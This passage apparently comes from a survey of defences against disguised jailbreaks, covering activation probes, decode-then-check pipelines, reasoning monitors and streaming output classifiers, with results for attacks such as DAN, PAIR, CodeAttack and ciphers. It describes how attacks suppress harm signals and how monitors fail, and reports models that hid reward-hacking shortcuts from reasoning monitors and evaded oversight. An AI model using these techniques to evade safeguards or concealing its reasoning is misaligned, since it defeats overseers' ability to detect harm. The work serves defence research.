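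The training did change the later step. On harmful prompts, the MLP updates pushed more strongly towards refusal in all 18 models, and this push moved towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of it before training and 64% afterwards. An intervention also supports a causal link between the two steps. When the researchers altered early attention updates, the refusal signal shifted, and resetting the later MLP updates to their original values removed much of that shift.

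In six Qwen models that reason before answering, harm could be detected throughout their reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only at the start of the answer. This fits the work on shallow refusal and is another reason to expect deferred answers to succeed.

### Attacks that suppress the signal

Other disguises seem to weaken the harm signal itself. Chua and colleagues measured successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B along the harm and refusal directions, first at the end of the prompt and then during the answer. For the answer, they calculated new directions from the average activation over its first 32 tokens. The new harm direction contrasts harmful answers with benign ones, and the new refusal direction contrasts refusals with harmful answers. The table shows the pattern at layer 27 of Llama, and Qwen's was similar.

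| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (a role-play persona) | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR (repeated rewording) | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| CodeAttack (a request hidden in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

The refusal signal therefore returned, at least partly, once the model was writing the harmful content, but by then it had little effect. The model kept complying with DAN and PAIR prompts even though the signal was strong in its answers. How much the signal returned is uncertain, because the researchers measured it for each attack at the token where it peaked.

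Weng and colleagues found that PAIR prompts kept some of their harm signal but produced only a weak refusal signal, roughly the reverse of what Chua and colleagues report. The two studies measured different parts of the network and defined refusal differently, so which signal an attack appears to suppress depends partly on how the signals are measured. Their results agree better on heavier disguises. In three models, Weng and colleagues found the weakest harm signal and the highest success rate for ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and nests it inside another task.

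With word substitution, an innocent word can take on the hidden meaning as the model processes the context. If "leek" stands for "murderer", a check at an early layer may still detect only the vegetable, while a check at a later layer could detect the hidden meaning. With a decomposition attack, there may be no harmful meaning to detect at any layer, because a reply about the boathouse key is harmless in itself.

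### Does a readable signal mean that the model recognises the harm?

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be harm. Liu and colleagues trained their probes on 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and 1,000 descriptions of scenes in the home. They matched the structure of the two sets to reduce superficial differences, but the sets still differ in subject. In Qwen3 4B, probes on the first layer's output already separated the two sets well, though the model has done little processing beyond the words at that point. This suggests that vocabulary accounts for much of the result.

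Results on other material were mixed. The researchers' detector, which combined several layers, was right 93% to 96% of the time on 200 sexual prompts that replaced sensitive words with innocent ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes flagged 91.1% of 5,000 jailbreak prompts about illegal and otherwise forbidden topics. But on a broader collection of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, the combined detector's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

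The difference between 41% and 6% also has a simpler explanation. A role-play wrapper leaves the harmful request in the prompt, so a probe that had learned only harmful vocabulary would still detect it. Liu and colleagues warn that separable activations do not show that a model understands malicious intent.

When Weng and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, the probes performed near chance, so the real ones were probably not just memorising examples. But this control doesn't rule out that the real probes were detecting differences in topic. Probes could detect harm even before chat training, so the signal may be part of how any capable language model represents a text's subject, and involve no judgement about whether to answer.

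The steering experiments are better evidence, because they changed the model's verdict on harm as well as a probe's reading. They support the view that models use a representation of harmfulness when they process ordinary requests. They don't show that the same representation is active, or that the model uses it, when the request is disguised. The signal that returns during an answer is weaker evidence still. A classifier reading the answer as text might also detect the harm, so the activations may only reflect what the model has just written.

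A signal can be useful for monitoring even if this question is unsettled, but it has to work against attackers who know about it. Liu and colleagues gave an automated attacker full access to their detector and let it adjust a string of characters after the harmful prompt. The attacker always beat a probe on one layer, taking 13.1 steps on average, while its success rate against the combined detector peaked at 58%. The paper's summary figure of over 94% accuracy under attack evidently comes from easier tests. Another version of the attack failed, but it also required the attacker to keep the activations close to those of a refused prompt. That made the task harder, and a real attacker wouldn't need to do it against this detector.

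### Turning the signal into a refusal

HARC retrains the model so that harm and refusal signals appear together. On harmful prompts, the training minimises

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where each p is the cosine similarity between the activation and the corresponding direction, and m is the target. The loss reaches zero only when both similarities are at least m. On harmless prompts, the training penalises any positive similarity. It applies the same rules to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that a signal that was missing from the prompt can still lead to a refusal. Other parts of the training teach explicit refusals and keep answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

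On Llama 3.1 8B, HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced it to 15.7%. Fine-tuning also raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding questions from 10.9% to 23.9%, whereas HARC lowered it to 3.5%. The clearest benefit of coupling the signals is therefore that the model refuses fewer harmless questions.

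HARC did much less against CodeAttack, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The method strengthens an existing signal, and these prompts contain almost none. On the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell further, from 68.8% to 24.2%. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC.

Weng and colleagues left the model unchanged and used both signals to choose which reminder, if any, to add to a prompt before the answer begins. The reminder could stress safety, helpfulness or both. They tested this across eight models, on jailbreaks that had mostly worked and on safe questions that the models had mostly refused. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 96.0% to 35.2%, and refusals of the safe questions fell from 88.7% to 55.7%. A fixed safety reminder cut the jailbreaks' success rate slightly further, to 30.5%, but the models still refused 85.2% of the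 safe questions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InDe-LLM*, address harmful prompts whose benign setting pulls their activations towards the harmless side. Their system projects the activations into a subspace chosen to isolate the harmful intention without affecting benign inputs. It then compares the result with the model's own representation of harm and, if they match, steers the activations towards refusal. In the two-number example, the projection would be like ignoring the number that a harmless story changes and reading only the other one. Across three models and ten attacks, InDe-LLM outperformed earlier defences by 27.2% to 43.5% and preserved high utility on benign inputs. These margins do not show what share of attacks still succeed. *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks* proposes a related method that learns from contrasting pairs of prompts to separate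 what a request seeks from how it is presented.

SafeProbing, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, developed, acts while the model writes. In spite of its name, it reads probabilities and not activations. The researchers had noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a disclaimer after harmful content. At a random 20% of the steps in an answer, SafeProbing temporarily adds "Note that this is" to the text so far and measures how readily a model would continue with "illegal and unethical". For a phrase of n tokens, the measure is

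L = −(1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ)

where P(dᵢ) is the probability of the phrase's i-th token, given everything before it. If L falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of more than about 13.5% per token, the system stops the answer and returns a refusal. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the model does the measuring, and the original model writes the answer.

The timing of the check had a large effect on Qwen2.5 7B. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that automatically searches for new strategies, the model gave safe responses 26.7% of the time without a defence, 28.8% with a single check at the end, and 96.0% with checks during the answer. Most of the ability to detect harm was present without fine-tuning. On three attacks, an untrained version of the check kept Qwen's responses safe 90.3% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the trained version. The untrained version wrongly refused 23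 XSTest questions, compared with 18 for the trained one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues interpret this as latent safety awareness, but the result depends heavily on the disclaimer's wording. During one attack on Qwen, the average L was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful", although the two phrases mean much the same thing. The method may partly measure which disclaimers are common in the model's training text.

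*TERM* uses no direction for harm or refusal at all. It measures attention entropy, which is low when a token draws on a few earlier tokens and high when it draws on many. While the model reads the prompt, the system records a baseline at one layer. If entropy stays above this baseline as the model writes, the system multiplies the layer's update for recent tokens by

ω = 1 − βC

where C is the accumulated signal, between 0 and 1, β sets the strength, and ω cannot go below −1. If β were 2, a signal of 0.25 would halve the update, and a signal of 0.75 would reverse it at half strength. This reversal is essential. When the researchers prevented it, the share of attacks that Llama 3.1 8B resisted fell from 97.0% to 41.7%. Without the prompt's own baseline, refusals of harmless questions rose from 1.4% to 77.8%.

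The next table gives results for HARC, SafeProbing and TERM. Each attack figure is an average over the study's own attacks. The last column gives refusals on XSTest. For TERM, it gives the average of refusals on XSTest and a similar set of questions.

| Defence | Model | Attack success without and with the defence | Refusals of harmless questions without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARC | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0%, 9.2% | 10.9%, 3.5% |
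| HARC | Qwen2.5 7B | 63.2%, 13.3% | 9.1%, 2.6% |
| SafeProbing | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0%, 4.9% | 18 questions with the defence |
| SafeProbing | Mistral 7B | 87.7%, 1.8% | 11 questions with the defence |
| TERM | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9%, 3.0% | 5.6%, 1.4% |
| TERM | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6%, 1.6% | 5.0%, 0.6% |
| TERM | Gemma 2 9B | 69.7%, 10.7% | 13.7%, 6.8% |

The attacks and judges differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. TERM also did much less for some other models, such as Qwen3 8B, where it reduced attack success only from 33.3% to 31.6%. On ciphers, attack success fell from 100% to 3% or less for the three models in the table. The intervention may have led the models to refuse, or it may have stopped them from decoding the cipher. Either way, TERM's success is not evidence that the models recognised the harm, since the researchers describe entropy as a control signal and not as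 a label of harmfulness.

All of these methods need more access than an ordinary chat service gives its customers. HARC trains the model's weights. TERM and InDe-LLM don't change the weights, but they read and change the model's activations as it runs, while the detector from Liu and colleagues only reads them. The untrained version of SafeProbing needs the least access. It only requires a service that lets customers extend a partial answer and returns the probabilities of chosen tokens, although the trained version needs a copy of the weights.

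Anyone can add these defences to an open model, but a user with the weights can also remove them. Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break HARC.

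## What can be caught in the text a model writes before its answer?

Reading activations requires access to the model and leaves doubt about what the signal means. Written text is easier to check, and a disguised request often becomes plain in it. A model does limited computation for each token, so it can solve a long cipher more easily by writing down the decoded words and continuing from them. The decoded question then appears in ordinary language, often before the user has received anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning, argues that monitoring may remain useful on tasks too hard to do without written steps, even if models start to write out less of their reasoning.

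How much the text before an answer reveals about a request's purpose depends on the disguise. A capable model can probably connect the leek with the harbourmaster without writing anything down. The study guide contains no code to break, but a model that plans before it writes might note "last chapter: the harbourmaster confesses". The question about the boathouse key is literal, so nothing the model writes before answering would reveal the reader's goal.

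A provider can require a separate decoding step, or it can read whatever reasoning the model produces anyway.

### Decoding first, then checking

Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, proposes that systems handle decoded text as new, untrusted input. In Schwarz's tests of four models, those that decoded hidden requests more reliably could also be more likely to go on and produce a harmful plan or program. The proposed remedy separates the two steps, so that decoding counts "as analysis, not as authorization". In the novel example, it could work like this:

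- A separate call to a model receives the message about vegetables, with an instruction to restate it plainly and not to answer it. This call has no access to the novel. It returns "Which character is the murderer?"
- The system checks that sentence against its policy, as if the reader had just typed it. The policy protects the ending, so the system refuses.
- If the reader had asked which vegetable runs the ferry, the restatement would pass and the chatbot would answer.

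The separation also helps if the coded message contains an order, such as "treat this reader as the author's editor". The policy check receives the order as text to judge before the chatbot can follow it. However, a decoder that is itself a language model could still obey the order, so its instructions need to be narrow. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes such instructions for grading attacks after they have been carried out. One model reads the attacker's prompt and writes directions for decoding a possible answer. Another applies those directions to the actual answer, and must not add, remove or correct anything even if the directions tell it to.

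The check fails if the decoder doesn't write down the hidden request. Suppose the reader sets up the vegetable code early in the conversation, but the decoder sees only the latest message. It returns "Which vegetable spoiled the soup?", which passes the check, and the chatbot, which has the whole conversation, replies "The leek." A riddle that the chatbot can solve but the decoder cannot would also pass. Using the same model for both jobs, with the same context, makes these failures less likely. It also avoids the main limit that Ball and colleagues proved. But the check would still miss the study-guide request, because even a perfect decoder would restate it as a request for a study guide.

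### How well decode-then-check works

The simplest decoders are ordinary programs. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for three disguises: Base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols; the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places; and translation into Zulu. The program tries to decode the message as Base64, then checks whether it is in Zulu, then tries each letter shift until a language detector recognises English. The result then goes to Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta.

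Across ten kinds of attack, including seven that the decoder does not handle, Llama Guard alone blocked 57.65% of prompts. Adding the decoder raised this to 76.23%. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard on examples of all ten attacks, it blocked 92.31% of prompts without the decoder and 94.05% with it, including 98.74% of the Base64 prompts. The fine-tuning examples were all harmful, so the classifier may have partly learned to flag the encodings themselves. With the decoder, the fine-tuned classifier flagged only 1.12% of 2,000 safe prompts, but those were in plain English, so this figure does not show how often it would flag harmless requests that involve a cipher.

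The vegetable game needs a decoder that understands language, so a fixed program cannot handle it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Blind, Not Weak* on two small models that accept text and images. They disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, including formal logic, classical language, code and text inside pictures. The system first transcribes any image. The main model is then told to restate the request in one or two sentences without solving it or complying with it, and a guard classifier judges the restatement. If the restatement passes, the main model answers the original input.

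Another version also runs the guard on the undecoded text, and blocks the request if either the decoded or the undecoded text looks harmful. The table gives results for two of the five guards, with Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the main model. An attack counts as successful if at least one of the eleven disguises works for that request. The harmless requests come from a set chosen to be difficult, and the model refused about a quarter of them without any defence.

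| Check | WildGuard: attack success | WildGuard: harmless requests refused | Llama Guard 3: attack success | Llama Guard 3: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 89% | 25.8% | 89% | 25.8% |
| Guard on the original text | 77% | 48.2% | 66% | 29.0% |
| Guard on the decoded text | 68% | 62.3% | 78% | 33.2% |
| Guard on both | 43% | 83.3% | 49% | 35.5% |

Llama Guard 3 did worse when it checked only the decoded prompts, mainly because of CodeAttack. It blocked 94% of CodeAttack prompts in their original form but only 21% after decoding, because the short restatement had lost the details that made the code recognisable as harmful. DoubtProbe treats this kind of loss as a warning sign, but here it only leaves the guard with less evidence. Checking both the original and decoded versions restores that evidence.

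Decoding helped more than the table suggests. It reduced the success of nine of the eleven disguises when each was counted separately, but most of that benefit disappears from the overall figure because an attacker can switch to CodeAttack. Decoding produced a statistically reliable improvement in nine of the ten combinations of guard and model when CodeAttack was left out, and in none when it was included.

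The refusals of harmless requests are harder to dismiss. None of the 30 configurations in the main experiment kept attack success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless requests. Changing the guards' thresholds or using a decoder ten times larger did not remove this trade-off. Combining the system with another defence, which paraphrases a prompt several times and takes a vote, cut attack success to 30% but still refused 84% of the harmless requests. These figures come from small models and a deliberately hard set of questions, so a commercial system might do much better on ordinary traffic. They do show that a decoder depends heavily on the classifier behind it. When the classifier is given more text to check, it also wrongly flags more harmless text as dangerous.

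Schwarz did not measure how well the proposed architecture works, so these experiments are more useful evidence on re-checking decoded text. They support checking the original text along with the decoded version.

### Training the model to check its own reasoning

The model can also do the checking as part of its reasoning. OpenAI introduced a way to train this in December 2024, described in *Deliberative Alignment* by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues. The method teaches a model the text of the rules and how to apply them, instead of leaving it to infer them from examples.

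In the first stage, a model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, and writes reasoning that refers to the policy before it answers. A judge model selects good examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In the second stage, a judge with access to the policy scores the model's answers, and reinforcement learning rewards those that score highly.

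The method suits coded requests because the model can apply the policy after decoding them. In one of the paper's examples, a request is written in a simple letter cipher and surrounded by instructions meant to make OpenAI's o1 comply. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, works through the policy and refuses. For the vegetable game, the equivalent reasoning would be "The leek is the harbourmaster, so this asks for the murderer, and the ending is secret."

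This leaves both the decoding and the decision to the same model, which Schwarz wants to avoid. If the reader's message persuades the model that the game is harmless, no independent check follows. The policy also helps only when the model recognises that it applies, and o3 apparently failed to recognise this when the pyrotechnics request resembled an engineering exercise.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

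A separate monitor can read the reasoning and stop the answer before the user sees it. The monitor needs a clear definition of what to flag, because a model may write down a harmful request in order to refuse it. A line that decodes a disguised request, such as "The leek is the harbourmaster", could come before either a refusal or an answer. If the provider wants to find users with harmful aims, both traces matter. If it wants only to block harmful answers, the monitor must predict whether the model will refuse.

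*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether a model's final answer to a harmful question will be safe. The monitor is a language model that reads the question and the reasoning about it, then thinks for as long as it needs before making a prediction. An answer counts as safe if it refuses or gives no useful help with the harmful request. The monitor is told that the question is harmful, so this design tests whether it can predict the outcome from the reasoning, not whether it can discover a disguised goal.

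A finer approach classifies each sentence of the reasoning. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces, using models from four families. Its 16 categories describe how a sentence contributes to a harmful outcome or helps to prevent it. These labels could separate a sentence that decodes a request from one that starts to carry it out. Existing monitors became much less accurate as the categories became more detailed, although fine-tuning improved them substantially. A monitor that can tell harmful traces from harmless ones may therefore still be poor at finding the sentence where the model, having decoded a request, starts planning to answer it.

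Studies of problems other than user misuse suggest that monitoring a model's reasoning can work. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o, given only written instructions, was very effective at detecting reward hacking in the reasoning of a more advanced model. Reward hacking means scoring well in training by a shortcut that does not properly complete the task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* adds that models misled by instructions planted in outside material often mention this in their reasoning. This case is closer to user misuse because the harmful goal comes from another person.

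A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, argues that what matters is whether an observer can identify a particular feature of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. In the detective novel example, the monitor needs to find only one sentence linking the leek to the murderer. If the model makes that link without writing it down, the rest of the reasoning may look like a harmless discussion of soup.

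### When training penalises what the model writes

Training can make a model more likely to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to discuss shortcuts less without learning to avoid them.

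Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that, over the course of training with a penalty on the model's reasoning, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

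Someone who counted only the mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number missing from the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could therefore have missed about four times as many. The run was small and did not contribute to a production model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other systems. The rise in unmentioned shortcuts is consistent with OpenAI's earlier finding that strong training pressure on reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

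Google's result concerns a model's own shortcuts and does not measure how well a monitor detects users' harmful requests. In that run, the model could earn a reward by taking shortcuts but was penalised for mentioning them, so it had an incentive to leave them out of its reasoning. With a coded request, the user is hiding the goal, and ordinary training gives the model no obvious incentive to leave out the decoded version. A provider could create one by penalising every trace that a misuse monitor flags. The model might then learn to answer the question about the leek without writing "murderer". It is probably safer to use the monitor's verdict to block answers and keep it out of training. Guan and colleagues took a similar precaution in the second stage of deliberative alignment, where the judge scored the answers without seeing the reasoning.

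Users may also be able to influence what the model writes before its answer. A reader could ask the chatbot to think only in vegetables, and the defence would be weaker if the model could do so and still solve the puzzle. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist.

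Newer designs may also do more of their reasoning outside the text. A TechCrunch report reposted as Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) described a technique called recurrent depth, which lets OpenAI's Astra do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. TNW (2026), a technology news site, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. That test also concerned the model's own behaviour rather than coded requests from users. With coded requests, a monitor will probably find the decoded question in fewer traces. A separate step that writes out the decoded request would still produce text to check, but only for codes that the decoder can put into words.

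## What is gained by checking the answer as it is written?

A monitor can learn little from a request for a study guide. But when the model reaches the last chapter and states the ending, a monitor that reads the answer can recognise it without guessing what the reader wanted. This helps less if the reader has already seen that part of the answer.

### Holding text back or sending it at once

The simplest output check waits for the complete answer. If the service withholds the answer until the check is done, the user never sees anything the check flags as harmful, but has to wait. A model that writes 40 tokens per second needs four seconds for a 160-token answer and 75 seconds for a 3,000-token study guide. If the service instead shows the text as the model writes it, the user has already read everything by the time the check finishes. Deleting the message from the screen doesn't help if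 the user has copied it.

Checking the answer as it is written reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's guardrail service. In the default mode, the service holds back one or more chunks of text, scans them and then sends them. In the other, it sends every chunk immediately, scans in the background and blocks only the chunks that follow a detection. The second mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the user has already received it.

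Stopping an answer late matters most when the harmful part is short. The sentence that names the harbourmaster reveals the whole ending, so a scan that finishes one chunk too late has failed. If the harmful part is a long set of instructions, a late stop still withholds the remaining steps.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) holds text back with little delay. The model writes each sentence into a hidden buffer. While it writes the next one, a small monitor reads the prompt and all the finished sentences of the answer. If the monitor finds nothing unsafe, the service shows the user the sentence just finished, so the user stays about one sentence behind the model.

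The researchers estimated the delay by replaying answers with an average of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks. Each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the added delay was only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because each check except the last finished while the model was writing the next chunk. At 320 tokens per second, the added delay was 102.5 milliseconds. The user also has to wait for the model to finish the first sentence.

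Frequent checks also give the monitor more chances to flag an innocent answer. If each of 16 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would stop about 15% of innocent answers. Checks on the same answer are not independent, but false alarms do add up in practice. Yu and colleagues ran several monitors on unfinished answers, although the monitors were designed for finished ones. On a test set that includes models' reasoning as well as their answers, three of these monitors flagged between 45% and 59% of safe responses at some point.

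SentGuard, which learned from partial answers, did much better. Across five test sets, it caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones. That false-positive rate would be far too high for a public service, although the test sets probably contain many more sensitive questions than ordinary traffic does. On one test set, training on partial answers as well as complete ones raised the share of unsafe responses caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

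### The Streaming Content Monitor

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), which checks every token. The team built SCM by adapting small Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained it on FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompt-answer pairs, of which roughly 12,800 contain harmful answers.

SCM reads the prompt and the answer so far, and gives each new token a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contribute to a harmful answer. During training, a second component scores the complete answer. The training minimises a combined loss:

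L = αL_token + (1 − α)L_answer + βL_logic

The first two terms measure errors in the token scores and the answer score, while α and β set the balance between the terms. The third term links the two kinds of score. If an answer is harmful, at least one of its tokens should be too. With c for the answer's score and m for the highest token score, this term is

L_logic = −log(1 − c + cm)

Suppose the answer scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2. The expression in brackets is 0.28, which gives a loss of about 1.27. If one token scores 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.09. The term therefore trains SCM to find harmful tokens in answers that it scores as harmful overall. It does almost nothing about false alarms, because when c is close to 0, the loss is also close to 0 regardless of the token scores.

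The results fit this explanation. When the researchers removed the third term from the largest version, the share of harmful answers that SCM caught fell from 97.2% to 92.4%, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 97.1% to 99.0%.

After training, SCM uses only the token scores. It counts the tokens that score above a threshold and stops the answer when the count reaches k. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. The main results use k = 4. The count never goes down, so a long innocent answer has more chances to reach four than a short one.

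The next table compares the macro F1 scores of SCM with those of ordinary classifiers built on the same Qwen models and trained on complete answers. The F1 score for a class of answers combines the share of the monitor's verdicts for that class that are correct and the share of the class that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Model size | Ordinary classifier, complete answers | Ordinary classifier, partial answers | SCM, partial answers |
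|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

SCM did about as well on partial answers as the ordinary classifiers did on complete ones, and at the largest size it did better. It detected harm after reading an average of 18% of an answer's tokens, and it caught more than 80% of harmful answers within the first 30%. When checking answers in parts, the largest ordinary classifier wrongly stopped about 37% of harmless ones, compared with about 2% for SCM.

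### What the token labels teach

These results depend on labels that mark harm only roughly. Li and colleagues created the labels by having a language model judge each sentence of an answer. Software then marked all the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, in every harmful sentence as harmful. If the novel's ending were the harmful content, the sentence "The harbourmaster carried a brass lamp to the boathouse and struck the shipowner" would train the monitor to treat "brass", "lamp" and "boathouse" as harmful words.

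The researchers acknowledge that this method may miss nuances. They had tried two alternatives. One marked words that an uncensored model found much more likely than a safety-trained model did, and the other had a language model delete as few words as possible to make the text harmless. They considered neither set of labels reliable, and monitors trained on them had macro F1 scores of 89.92 and 92.76, against 97.91 for the chosen method. This comparison shows that the chosen labels help SCM classify whole answers, but not whether SCM learns from them where the harm begins.

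In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 answers, then compared where the first one appeared with where each monitor stepped in. SCM and another monitor trained on token labels tended to stop before any unsafe content had appeared. Stopping early is useful when the answer is harmful, but it suggests that the monitor reacts to the topic or to individual words, and so could also stop a harmless answer on the same subject. *FreoStream* (2026), which proposes another streaming monitor, reports that existing ones often block sensitive but harmless text and become weaker against jailbreaks.

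The 18% figure is also weak evidence about answers that leave the harmful content until late. In FineHarm, harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the harmful answers, so there is usually some harmful content to detect near the start. A study guide that reveals the murderer in its last chapter has nothing harmful in its first 18%, so a monitor that stopped it there would be relying on a guess based on the prompt.

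SCM did worse on other researchers' data. When Fang and colleagues tested it, its F1 scores for harmful answers were 83.4 and 80.4 on two sets and 59.8 on a third, SafeRLHF. The lowest score may be due more to the data than to the monitor. Fang and colleagues report an F1 score of 63.2 on SafeRLHF for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, whereas Yu and colleagues report 93.2 for what appears to be the same monitor. The two teams' scores are within a point of each other on another test set, so they probably used different parts of SafeRLHF or labelled it differently.

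This also affects the comparison with NExT-Guard, which doesn't need token labels. NExT-Guard takes a monitor trained on complete answers and uses a sparse autoencoder to break its activations down into many separate features. It selects the features that differ most between safe and unsafe examples, and stops an answer when their weighted total gets too high. NExT-Guard's average score was 84.3, against 74.5 for SCM, but nearly all of the difference comes from SafeRLHF. On the other two sets, both averaged about 82.

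*Kelp* (2025) describes another way to avoid token labels. Its training uses one label for the whole answer, on the assumption that the text starts out harmless, that its last tokens match the label, and that the danger doesn't decrease along the way. These assumptions suit the study guide well, but not an answer that is harmful from its first sentence.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

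SCM and SentGuard both use the prompt when they judge the answer. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, so users could evade it by giving dangerous things harmless code names. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example in which "food flavorings" stood for chemical reagents. The output classifier had only the answer, which read as advice about flavourings, and the prompt classifier had to detect the danger before the model had written anything.

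Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first evaluates the prompt alone, then evaluates each new batch of tokens together with the prompt as the model writes. The system saves its computation for the earlier text so it doesn't reprocess the whole exchange each time.

In the vegetable game, the exchange classifier reads both the answer, "The leek", and the rule that the leek is the harbourmaster. It can also help when the user scatters the pieces of a question through a long document, because the model often puts them back together at the start of its answer. The reassembled text looks like the coded text that the prompt classifier had already learned to block, which may be why the exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers found that their standard prompt classifier worked well when it continued reading into the answer.

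Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the two designs so that it could compare them. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for one method that worked on as many as possible. A language model graded the answers against a list of important details. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it obtained at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

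Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

The number of vulnerabilities found per query fell by about half, but only 15 were found across both systems. If the systems were equally robust and every query were independent, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers don't think this had much effect. The better reason to expect an improvement is that the exchange classifier has information that the old output classifier lacked. But it cost 50% more to run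 than the old system because a larger model had to read every answer.

### Using the expensive check only when needed

Most exchanges are harmless, so running the best classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developers could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

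The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses 0.33 units and the second an average of 0.1, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the updated large classifier rather than the cascade, since the updated classifier alone used a third as much compute as the original.

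Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five produced detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore show how hard the system was for participants to break, and a well-resourced attacker may do better.

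In a cascade, the second classifier checks only what the first one flags. A better second classifier can reduce false alarms and judge difficult cases, but it can't catch a disguised attack that the first one labeled harmless.

### Probes that follow the answer

A probe needs the least computation of any first stage, because it reads activations that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

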